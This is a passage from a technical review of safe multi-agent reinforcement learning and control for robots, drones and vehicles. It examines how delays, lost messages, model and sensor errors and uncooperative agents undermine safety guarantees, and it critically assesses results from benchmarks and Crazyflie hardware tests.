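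Learned certificates have the same weakness. Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, trained a controller and a barrier function without delay and then tested them with delayed messages. The share of test episodes without a collision fell considerably. Adding a trained predictor reversed much of this drop, but the robots settled further from their goals as the delay grew. The predictor is a neural network without a proven error limit, so the original theorem no longer applies.

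A finite-state shield can account exactly for a fixed, known delay if its model also records the actions taken since the last observation. *CALF* (2026) points out that the number of states then grows exponentially with the delay. For two robots with five actions each, a delay of five steps multiplies the number of states by $25^5$, or almost ten million.

Smith and colleagues trained with delayed messages and used a barrier filter with widened margins. In 50 simulated episodes with a two-step delay, their method had two collisions, compared with 15 for a method that ignored delay in training and 42 for their own method without the filter. This is a large improvement, but the two collisions are inconsistent with the claim that the filter provides formal safety guarantees. Such a guarantee would need a limit on the delay and a margin derived from that limit.

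### Lost messages and unsynchronised decisions

When a message is lost, the receiver's information keeps getting older. Suppose robots send 20 messages a second and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost. Information becomes more than 0.25 seconds old after five losses in a row. That happens about 0.65 times an hour on each one-way link, or about once a minute across the 90 links among ten robots. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for instance when a wall blocks the signal, which makes long gaps more frequent.

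A margin based on a maximum age therefore needs a second rule for when the age exceeds that maximum. A warehouse robot can stop, provided its margin still covers the stopping distance at that moment. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) instead includes delay and random message loss in the model for which it computes a barrier certificate, though only for a single controller that communicates with its equipment over a network. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is lower because it accounts for both.

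Agents that decide at different times can also adopt conflicting plans. Suppose two drones each plan a new route through the same gap and check it against the other's current plan. Neither current plan uses the gap, so both checks succeed and both drones switch to the conflicting routes.

*Robust MADER* (Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a waiting period. A drone publishes its new plan but keeps following the old one while it checks the new plan against incoming messages. It adopts the new plan only if no conflict appears, and until it announces its choice, the others must avoid both plans. If the waiting period is at least as long as the longest possible message delay, then whenever two drones' plans conflict, at least one of the drones learns of it before committing. The paper proves this by going through the 12 possible orders in which the messages can be sent and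 received.

In simulations of ten drones swapping places, their earlier planner, which lacked the waiting period, avoided collisions in 95% of runs with no added delay and in 70% with a delay of 300 milliseconds. The new planner avoided collisions in every run, but the drones flew more slowly. With ten moving obstacles and a delay of 50 milliseconds, the average travel time rose from 10.5 to 15.8 seconds. A few runs of the new planner also ended in deadlock.

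The proof does not cover messages that never arrive, and the longest delay can be hard to know in advance. In a flight with six real drones, the average delay was 50 milliseconds but the longest was 483, so a waiting period of twice the average would have been too short. Kondo and colleagues mention another planner that tolerates lost messages and does not need to know the longest delay, but it restricts the routes more and guarantees safety only at discrete points along them. Both methods also require drones to share plans. A learned policy that outputs only its next action would need something to share, such as the braking path that follows that action.

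Some barrier functions depend on time as well as on the state, so robots whose clocks disagree evaluate slightly different functions. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) reports safety violations from such clock errors. With random delays of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the average separation under a time-dependent barrier fell to about 0.78 metres, below the required 1 metre.

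### Errors in the model

A barrier filter limits how fast $h$ falls in the model. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, $h$ falls faster than the filter calculates, and the system can leave the safe set. A robust barrier function allows for the largest possible error. If the real rate of change of the state differs from the model's by at most $D$, the condition becomes

$$\dot h_{\text{model}}(x,u) - \|\nabla h(x)\|\, D \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(x).$$

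The extra term covers the worst direction in which the error could push the state.

Suppose that the combined deceleration of the two closing robots may fall short of the command by up to 0.4 metres per second squared. It is not enough to request 0.4 more, because at the edge of the safe set the filter already requests the maximum of 4. The safe set must shrink as well. If the barrier function assumes a deceleration of 3.6, the filter never requests more than 3.6 + 0.4 = 4 inside the new safe set, so an acceptable action always exists. The robots then need

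$$\frac{4^2}{2 \times 3.6} = 2.22 \text{ metres}$$

instead of 2. This is a modest price, but the guarantee is only as good as the evidence for $D$. The worn tyres in the earlier example would cause a shortfall of 0.8, twice what this margin covers. Engineers can estimate $D$ from recorded runs, which makes the premise statistical.

Few experiments isolate the effect of a wrong model. Hardware tests by Smith and colleagues, for example, combine errors in the model, sensors and communication. On a miniature three-lane highway, policies trained with random noise in their observations had two collisions without obstacles and five with two obstacles. Policies trained with realistic delays and protected by the filter had none.

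### Robust Markov games and worst-case return

Distributionally robust Markov games represent model error as a change in the transition probabilities. Each agent evaluates a joint policy by its worst expected return over all transition distributions within a chosen distance $\rho$ of the model. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses the total-variation distance (TV), which is the largest change in the probability of any event. If $p$ is the modelled distribution of the next state and $u(s')$ is the value of continuing from state $s'$, the worst-case value is

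$$\min_{q:\ \mathrm{TV}(q,p) \le \rho}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,u(s').$$

For example, if a delivery is worth 10 and succeeds with probability 0.9, its expected value is 9. With $\rho = 0.1$, the worst-case value is 8.

Wang proves how many simulated transitions are enough to learn a robust coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint policy that recommends an action to each agent, such that no agent can raise its worst-case return by more than $\varepsilon$ by ignoring the recommendations. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number is

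$$\frac{S\,A_*\,H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A_*$ the largest number of actions that any one agent has, and $H$ the number of steps. $D$ here is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$, with the smallest $\rho$ of any agent. The earlier bound for the same model grows with the number of joint actions, and so exponentially with the number of agents. The new one grows only logarithmically with it.

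The new bound grows more slowly with the number of agents, but its higher powers of $H$, $D$ and $1/\varepsilon$ make the method impractical. With five actions per agent, ten steps, and $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ both 0.1, the new bound is lower than the old one only for teams of twelve or more, ignoring constants. For twelve agents, 100 states and 95% confidence, the theorem's settings require about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ simulated transitions. A device must also draw a joint recommendation in every state and send each agent its part, so the agents again depend on timely messages.

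The theorem does not limit safety violations, because the model contains rewards but no safety constraint. The conditions that are worst for return need not be worst for safety: slow motors may delay deliveries most, while weak brakes cause the most collisions. A robust safety guarantee therefore requires its own worst case, such as

$$\max_{P' \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P'}\Big[\sum_t U_t\Big] \le c,$$

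where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible transition models, $U_t$ marks a collision step and $c$ is the permitted average. A collision penalty in the reward gives only an indirect limit. If a run earns 100 for success and −100 for a collision, a worst-case return of 80 still allows collisions in 10% of runs.

Wang's uncertainty sets also cannot support a guarantee that collisions never happen. They allow the system to move, with probability $\rho$, to any state in the model after any action, including a collision. With $\rho = 0.01$ and 500 steps, the worst-case chance of a collision is at least 99.3% for every policy. To rule out collisions, engineers need a set that excludes physically impossible transitions, as a shield's transition list does.

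### Sensor errors

A filter can correct a learned policy's response to a perturbed reading only if the filter's own data are accurate enough. A measurement-robust barrier function uses the worst state consistent with the reading and its error bounds. If the range error is at most 0.2 metres and the speed error at most 0.3 metres per second, the two robots need a measured gap of $4.3^2/8 + 0.2 = 2.5$ metres at a measured closing speed of 4 metres per second, instead of the 2 metres they would need with exact measurements.

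Many sensor models have no such limit. In the swarm simulation, range errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the margin is 40 centimetres. The probability that an error exceeds the margin is of the order of one in 100,000, but 100 drones take about 100,000 measurements a second. Safety can therefore be guaranteed only with a stated probability.

The duration of an error matters as much as its size. In their main runs, Mikołajczyk and colleagues drew new noise every 10 milliseconds, before a drone could move far. A real receiver keeps each measurement until the next message arrives. When the simulation also held each measurement, with 100 drones and a round of 125 milliseconds, 48% of the drones collided, compared with none when the noise was redrawn every 10 milliseconds. The same persistent noise without delay caused no collisions. Delay and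 sensor error use up the same margin, so engineers cannot test them separately and assume that the system is safe when both occur.

Removing all noise did not always help. In a layout with a pillar behind the gate, 36% of a 50-drone swarm never reached the goal when positions were exact, compared with 8% when they were noisy. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest that noise breaks the symmetry when drones block each other.

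Voltage control tolerates a constant sensor offset better. An inverter whose sensor reads 1% too high still stabilises the voltage, but at a level 1% too low.

### Neighbours that do not cooperate

A robot that cannot rely on its neighbour can treat the neighbour as a worst-case obstacle. The two closing robots then need 4 metres instead of 2 if the neighbour holds its speed. If the neighbour accelerates to a top speed of 3 metres per second, the robot needs 6 metres and must then keep backing away at that speed, so no distance is enough if there is a wall behind it. This approach requires only limits on the neighbour's speed and acceleration, not information about its intentions, but it uses the most space and can leave the robot with no permitted way forward.

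Predicting neighbours' movements saves space but adds an assumption that can be wrong. One predictor in the swarm simulation assumed that every neighbour follows the shared routing plan, but congestion and the safety filter held the drones to about half the planned speed. Each drone therefore gave way to neighbours that were not where it predicted, and between 59 and 93% of the drones never reached the goal. In swarms of 25 and 50, more drones collided than without any prediction, even though all the drones ran the same software.

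Human drivers are harder to predict, and a statistical margin can meet its coverage target while still failing for the dangerous ones. Suppose 5% of drivers are aggressive and always leave the predicted region, while all others stay inside it. The margin then covers 95% of encounters and meets a 90% target, but it fails in every encounter with an aggressive driver.

Traffic rules and contracts let an agent rely on what others are obliged to do instead of predicting what they will do. A car at 30 metres per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop. If it may assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, a gap of 34 metres is enough. That gap is too short if the car ahead hits a stationary truck and stops almost at once. The contracts of Adalat and colleagues likewise depend on other agents keeping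 their promises.

Xu and colleagues' vehicle filter relies on every vehicle to cooperate, but a human driver does not broadcast a braking plan or guarantee a reaction time. At the roundabout, the filtered policies typically accepted a gap of 1.4 seconds. An approaching car driven by a human with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would reach the entry before the driver began to brake. The collision-free result came from replacing the human drivers, so it is weak evidence that the filter would be safe alongside them.

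Even fully automated machines may fail to cooperate if they come from different makers. In the swarm, the two drones of a pair divide the barrier requirement, and the one nearer the goal takes up to 75%. Suppose one maker's robot uses this rule and takes 30% of a required deceleration of 2.37 metres per second squared, while the other maker's robot always takes half. Together they brake at only 1.9 metres per second squared, although each follows its own design correctly. Late information can cause the same shortfall between identical robots, because each may calculate that the other is nearer the goal. A common standard could fix the split in advance, but every maker would have to implement it and preserve it in every later software update.

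Communication still helps when only some vehicles have it. In simulated traffic that included unconnected vehicles, Smith and colleagues found that the filter changed 11.4% of actions when the connected cars exchanged messages, compared with 18.7% when they did not.

### Monitoring the premises during operation

Timeliness is the easiest premise to monitor, since a time stamp on each message gives its age if the clocks agree. A robot can monitor its model by comparing predicted and measured acceleration, but this tests the model only for manoeuvres the robot has made. If it drives gently for months, the comparison will not detect that the brakes have lost a fifth of their full force, so the robot also needs occasional brake tests. Comparing two independent sensors can expose a fault in one of them, but not an error that affects both, such as one caused by fog in front of two cameras.

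A robot can also check whether its neighbours behave as agreed, but it detects a breach only after it has happened, so the check is useful only if the robot can still respond safely. If the two robots are 3 metres apart and need 2 metres to stop, they use up the spare metre in 0.25 seconds at a closing speed of 4 metres per second. They must detect the breach, communicate it and switch to the backup controller within that time. If this takes longer, they must keep a larger distance even during normal operation.

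In the table, "needed" means that the proof no longer applies if the premise fails.

| Kind of guarantee | Timely information | Model covers the real dynamics | Accurate sensors | Others follow the assumed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | Same delays as in training | Same dynamics as in training | Same errors as in training | Same policies as in training |
| Shield for a finite model | Needed, except where an agent's own observations are enough | Needed for every possible transition | Needed to identify the model state | Needed, except for masks that are safe whatever others do |
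| Barrier function or backup controller | Needed, or a margin for the maximum age | Needed, or a margin for the maximum error | Needed, or a margin for the maximum error | Needed, except with worst-case margins |
| Learned certificate | Needed | Needed if the method uses a model; otherwise same dynamics as in training | Needed | Needed |
| Stability of local voltage control | No messages between inverters needed | Needed for the grid equations and gain limits | A constant offset shifts the final voltage | Needed: every controller within its limits |
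| Limit from test runs | Same delays as in the tests | Same dynamics as in the tests | Same errors as in the tests | Same policies as in the tests |
| **Can it be monitored?** | Yes, with time stamps and matching clocks | Partly, for manoeuvres already made | Partly, but not for errors that sensors share | Only after a breach |

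## Measured safety on benchmarks and hardware

In 2021 there was no public benchmark for safe MARL, so Gu and colleagues built two to test MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite add hazards and safety costs to existing robot simulators. A third benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, simulates many copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor. Measurements on these benchmarks show how the algorithms behave when the premises of their theorems hold only approximately.

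### What the benchmarks count

In most of these tasks the agents are parts of a single robot. HalfCheetah, for example, is a running robot whose six joints Gu and colleagues divide among two, three or six agents. The table lists the tasks for which they give thresholds. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, or 2,000 for the last task.

| Task | Agents | A step costs 1 if | Threshold | Violations allowed at a steady rate |
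|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 or 4 | The robot is within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over | 0.2 | 2 in 1,000 steps |
| ManyAgent Ant | 2, 3 or 6 | The same | 1 | 10 in 1,000 steps |
| HalfCheetah | 2, 3 or 6 | The robot is within 9 metres of a moving obstacle | 5 | 50 in 1,000 steps |
| TwoArmPegInHole | 2 or 14 | The peg touches or comes too close to marked areas | 30 | 600 in 2,000 steps |

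The last column follows from the formal definition of the constraint, which discounts costs by a factor of 0.99 per step. A robot that violates the rule in 5% of steps has an expected discounted cost of about 5. Late violations count for much less. If a HalfCheetah policy keeps its distance for 300 steps and then violates the rule at all of the remaining 700, its discounted cost is 4.9, which is within the limit.

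HalfCheetah starts to accumulate cost at a distance of 9 metres from an obstacle, so a unit of cost does not mean a collision. The walls of its corridor carry no cost, so the robot could scrape along them and still record zero cost.

The benchmarks resemble only a small part of the systems MARL is meant to control. The joints of one robot cannot drive into each other as two cars can, and one computer could normally read all of them without delay. Gu and colleagues justify dividing one robot among several agents by citing modular robots, which engineers assemble from separate units, and robot arms whose internal communication has failed. These are real uses, but the benchmark results provide little evidence about controlling the spacing of vehicles or the voltage on a power line. The policies also train and run in the same simulator, so the tests do not cover errors in its model of the physical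 system. Gu and colleagues leave physical tests to future work.

The costs in the MuJoCo tasks do not quite match the theory either. In Gu and colleagues' constrained Markov game, an agent's cost depends on the current state and that agent's own action. The tasks calculate it from the position of the robot's body after all the agents have moved, so it depends on the joint action. Assigning the cost one step later would remove the mismatch.

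### The first results for MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds and plotted the costs and rewards over time. The two safe algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, started with unsafe policies but soon reduced the cost to about zero in the MuJoCo tasks and almost zero in the peg task. IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which have no safety constraints, continued to violate the rules. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward.

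Safety constraints did not always reduce the reward. On the Ant tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian got a higher reward than MAPPO, which has no constraint. However, neither safe algorithm got a higher reward than HAPPO on any task.

These results are good evidence that both algorithms can learn to avoid a clearly marked hazard in simulation. Because the first policies were unsafe, the results don't show that the algorithms satisfy the constraint at every iteration. The plots are also too coarse to show whether the algorithms meet the strictest limit, which is 0.2 on the Ant tasks, because a curve that looks like zero could be above or below it.

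Five seeds give little evidence of how reliable the training is. If training failed one time in three, five successes in a row would still occur 13% of the time. Running more test episodes with the same five policies would measure those policies more precisely, but it would not show how often training produces a bad one.

### Two robot hands and six agents

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested both algorithms on a harder task in Isaac Gym. Six agents control parts of two robot hands, which must turn two objects around each other. The safety cost of a step is 1 if one particular finger of the first hand moves beyond a set range and 0 otherwise, even if an object is dropped.

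Zhu and colleagues also tested two newer algorithms. HASAC-Lag penalizes expected cost, as MAPPO-Lagrangian does. WCMASAC penalizes the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth, so that many good runs cannot offset a few very bad ones. The table shows the average reward and cost per episode without disturbance, and the cost when they added a random error of up to ±0.06 to every reading of one or three agents.

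| Algorithm | Reward, undisturbed | Cost, undisturbed | Cost, one agent with errors | Cost, three agents with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 66.1 | 95.8 | 128.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 618.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 26.9 | 37.4 | 46.9 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 8.1 |

MACPO had by far the highest cost, even though it has a theorem stating that its policies remain feasible at every iteration. MAPPO-Lagrangian has no such theorem but had zero cost under random sensor errors. Deliberately chosen sensor errors raised the costs of all four algorithms, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, so its results under random errors do not guarantee safety under other errors.

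MACPO may have met its constraint despite a cost of 66.1, because each unit of cost is a breach of the finger rule and a constrained Markov game permits breaches up to a threshold. A policy with this cost would exceed a limit of 5 but satisfy a limit of 100. The number of steps on which the finger was out of range is also uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues define the team's cost as the sum of its agents' costs. It would be about 66 per episode if each such step adds 1 to the team's cost, but only about 11 if each step adds 1 to the cost of each of the six agents.

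The effect of random error on MACPO is less certain than it appears from the averages. Zhu and colleagues report a spread of 30.2 around the average cost of 95.8. If that spread is the standard deviation between episodes, five episodes would give a 95% confidence interval from about 58 to 133, which includes the undisturbed cost. With 100 episodes, the interval would run from about 90 to 102. The steady rise in cost from one to three affected agents makes a real effect more likely.

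The comparison between HASAC-Lag and WCMASAC is fairer, because Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rates, batch size and discount factor for both. WCMASAC had about a quarter of HASAC-Lag's cost and a higher reward. This suggests that penalising the worst outcomes can help. However, WCMASAC also learns the whole distribution of costs, while HASAC-Lag learns only the mean, and either change could explain the difference.

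### Why the stronger theorem had the higher cost

MACPO also had the lowest reward of the four, so its violations did not bring extra reward. It more likely learned the task less well, which could have several causes, including the training settings.

Zhu and colleagues trained MACPO with a discount factor of 0.96 and MAPPO-Lagrangian with 0.99, whereas Gu and colleagues had used 0.99 for both. The lower value makes the constraint much weaker. If the finger leaves its range at step 100 of a long episode and stays out for 66 steps, the discounted cost is 17.7 with a factor of 0.99, but only 0.39 with 0.96. With 0.96, even a finger that is always out of range has a discounted cost of at most 25, so every policy would satisfy a threshold of 30, as in the peg task. A policy can thus have a high total cost and still satisfy the discounted constraint that the algorithm uses.

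The practical version of MACPO also takes steps far too large for its theorem. Zhu and colleagues limit the average KL divergence per update to 0.0065, and at that limit the theorem yields no useful prediction about the trained policy, so the measured cost does not contradict it.

MAPPO-Lagrangian can work well without a proof on a task where violations are easy to avoid. A large enough penalty on cost makes the agents keep the finger still, and they lose little reward if the hands can turn the objects without moving it. Its result may not carry over to tasks where safety and reward conflict. In the navigation task of Deng and colleagues, MACPO was safer than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

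Studies that name the same algorithm may also run it with different settings. Gu and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 for the Lagrange multiplier, as do Zhu and colleagues. That is 10,000 times the rate in the official code, according to the DGPPO study.

The average cost also doesn't show how violations are distributed across episodes. An average of 66.1 could come from about 66 violations in every episode, which a single test would reveal, or from 661 in one episode out of ten and none in the others, in which case most tests would find no violations.

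Studies measure safety in different units. Suppose eight drones fly for 1,000 steps, and two of them touch for five steps. The table gives the score for this flight under several of the studies' definitions.

| Measure | Score for the same flight |
|---|---|
| Share of agents without a collision | 75% |
| Share of runs without a collision | 0% |
| Share of time steps without a collision | 99.5% |
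| Total cost, charged once per step | 5 |
| Total cost, charged to each drone involved | 10 |

Under a threshold of 5 on undiscounted cost, this flight is acceptable if the cost counts once per step but unacceptable if it counts for each drone. Ranking methods from different studies is therefore meaningless unless someone recalculates the results with one definition. Even within one study, the choice of measure can decide the ranking. A policy with rare but long contacts can rank above one with many brief contacts on the share of safe runs, but below it on total cost.

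### Crazyflie flights with GCBF+

Hardware tests include the delays, air currents and imperfect motors that a simulator may leave out. The learned GCBF+ policy has flown on Crazyflies, drones that weigh about 27 grams. In the main test, six drones started on a circle and each flew to the opposite side, so their paths crossed near the centre. The researchers repeated this swap 32 times without a collision. They also flew it with up to eight drones.

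In eight further flights, six drones swapped places among large fixed obstacles, and all arrived safely. In another test, the obstacle was a drone on a tripod that a person carried around without a set path. In the last test, four drones took off from four moving ground robots, and each landed on the robot opposite. The researchers report that the drones stayed safe in the last two tests.

Four base stations at the corners of the flight area supplied the drones' position data. The drones had no laser scanners, so software used each position to calculate what a scanner would have measured. One laptop computed the actions of all the drones 50 times a second and sent them by radio. The policy uses only local information for each drone, but these flights did not test it on drones that must detect each other and the obstacles with their own sensors, or on drones whose data disagree.

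The control system had no separate safety filter, so the flights tested the learned policy more directly than if a filter had corrected its mistakes. The laptop converted each acceleration from the policy into a target position and velocity 50 milliseconds ahead, and a conventional controller on the drone followed the target. The flights also tested the policy under model error, because it had trained on simulated drones that accelerate exactly as commanded.

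The hardware flights used too few drones to test the claim that GCBF+ works for large teams. Training used eight agents, and no flight used more. The results with 1,024 agents come only from simulation.

### Drones that carry a load together

Choi, So and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a policy on several Crazyflie drones carrying one load on cables, so that each drone's movement pulls on the load and, through it, on the other drones. They trained the policy in simulation with DGPPO, the method that learns a certificate from observed runs. They report reliable transport with teams of up to six drones, one more than in training, without further training on the real drones. In some flights, other teams of drones served as moving obstacles.

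The deliberately simple simulator models the drones as points in a horizontal plane and each cable as a spring, and ignores slack cables and tilting of the load. To make the policy tolerate the resulting errors, Choi and colleagues varied the team size between three and five drones and the spring stiffness by a factor of six. They also added random errors of up to 5% to positions and 30% to velocities. Training took about 12 hours on one workstation. They then tested teams of three to eight drones in simulation, with 125 random scenarios per team size.

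This kind of training makes a policy more robust without proving that it is safe. Choi and colleagues add a theorem to connect the simulated policy to a real drone, which moves continuously while the policy decides only every 0.1 seconds. The policy sets a target position for each interval, and the controller on the drone keeps the drone within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Let $h(o)$ be positive when the observation $o$ is unsafe. The theorem requires the policy to keep

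$$h(o) + L_h L_o\,\varepsilon \le 0$$

at every decision, where $L_h$ limits how fast $h$ changes with the observation and $L_o$ how fast the observation changes with the drone's position. The extra term is a margin for the distance between the drone and its target, and is meant to keep the drone safe between decisions as well.

The margin $\varepsilon$ must be at least half the distance the target jumps, because the drone must be within $\varepsilon$ of both the old and the new target positions when the jump happens. A drone flying at 1 metre per second needs its target to move forward 10 centimetres at each decision, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 5 centimetres. For comparison, each drone in the simulation has a radius of 9 centimetres.

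The proof also wrongly assumes that a drone's observation stays constant between decisions because its own target does, when in fact the other drones keep moving. If two drones have targets exactly as far apart as the theorem requires and each drifts 5 centimetres towards the other, the distance between them shrinks by 10 centimetres, but the margin covers only 5. Doubling the margin would solve this for two drones that both follow targets. For obstacles that don't follow targets, such as another team, the margin would have to cover the furthest they can move in 0.1 seconds.

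A third difficulty is that each drone knows little about its teammates. In the simulation, drones exchange information only when their centres are within 25 centimetres of each other. Each drone has a radius of 9 centimetres, so the gap between them is then only 7 centimetres. At a closing speed of half a metre per second, they would touch after 0.14 seconds, between the first and second decision. The cables usually keep teammates apart, since each drone has its own place around the load. But the theorem assumes that the policy can keep the tightened limit using local observations, and at such a distance it may already be too late to do so.

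The theorem gives the margin a safe policy would need, but it also assumes that the trained policy keeps the tightened limit at every decision. As with GCBF+, training encourages this but does not guarantee it. The flights are therefore evidence about the policy only in the situations that Choi and colleagues tested.

### Why zero violations is not a proof

By the formula for failure-free tests, the 32 exchanges without a collision give a 95% upper limit of 8.9% on the chance of a collision per flight. For the eight flights among fixed obstacles, the limit is 31%. The filter-free policies of Gadipudi and colleagues failed in one of 18 flights, which gives a limit of 24% on their failure rate. The 100-car test ran the learned controller on only three mornings, and its larger fleet does not make up for the small number of trials.

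Repeating one manoeuvre also tests few situations. The drones in the exchange always start on the same kind of circle with the same goals, and the flights differ mainly because of small disturbances. Suppose the policy always fails when three drones reach the centre within a tenth of a second of each other, which happens in one flight out of 200. There would then be an 85% chance that 32 flights never include this case. A proof of safety would have to cover it, because a theorem about a safe set applies to every state in the set, including those that no test has reached.

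Test records can include more than a count of violations. For the 32 exchanges, the researchers recorded the smallest distance between any two drones in each flight. If that distance is always 20 centimetres above the limit, the result is more reassuring than if it is sometimes only 1 centimetre above it, although both records show zero collisions. Engineers can also use close calls to find a weakness before it causes damage, then start new flights from the states that came closest to a collision.
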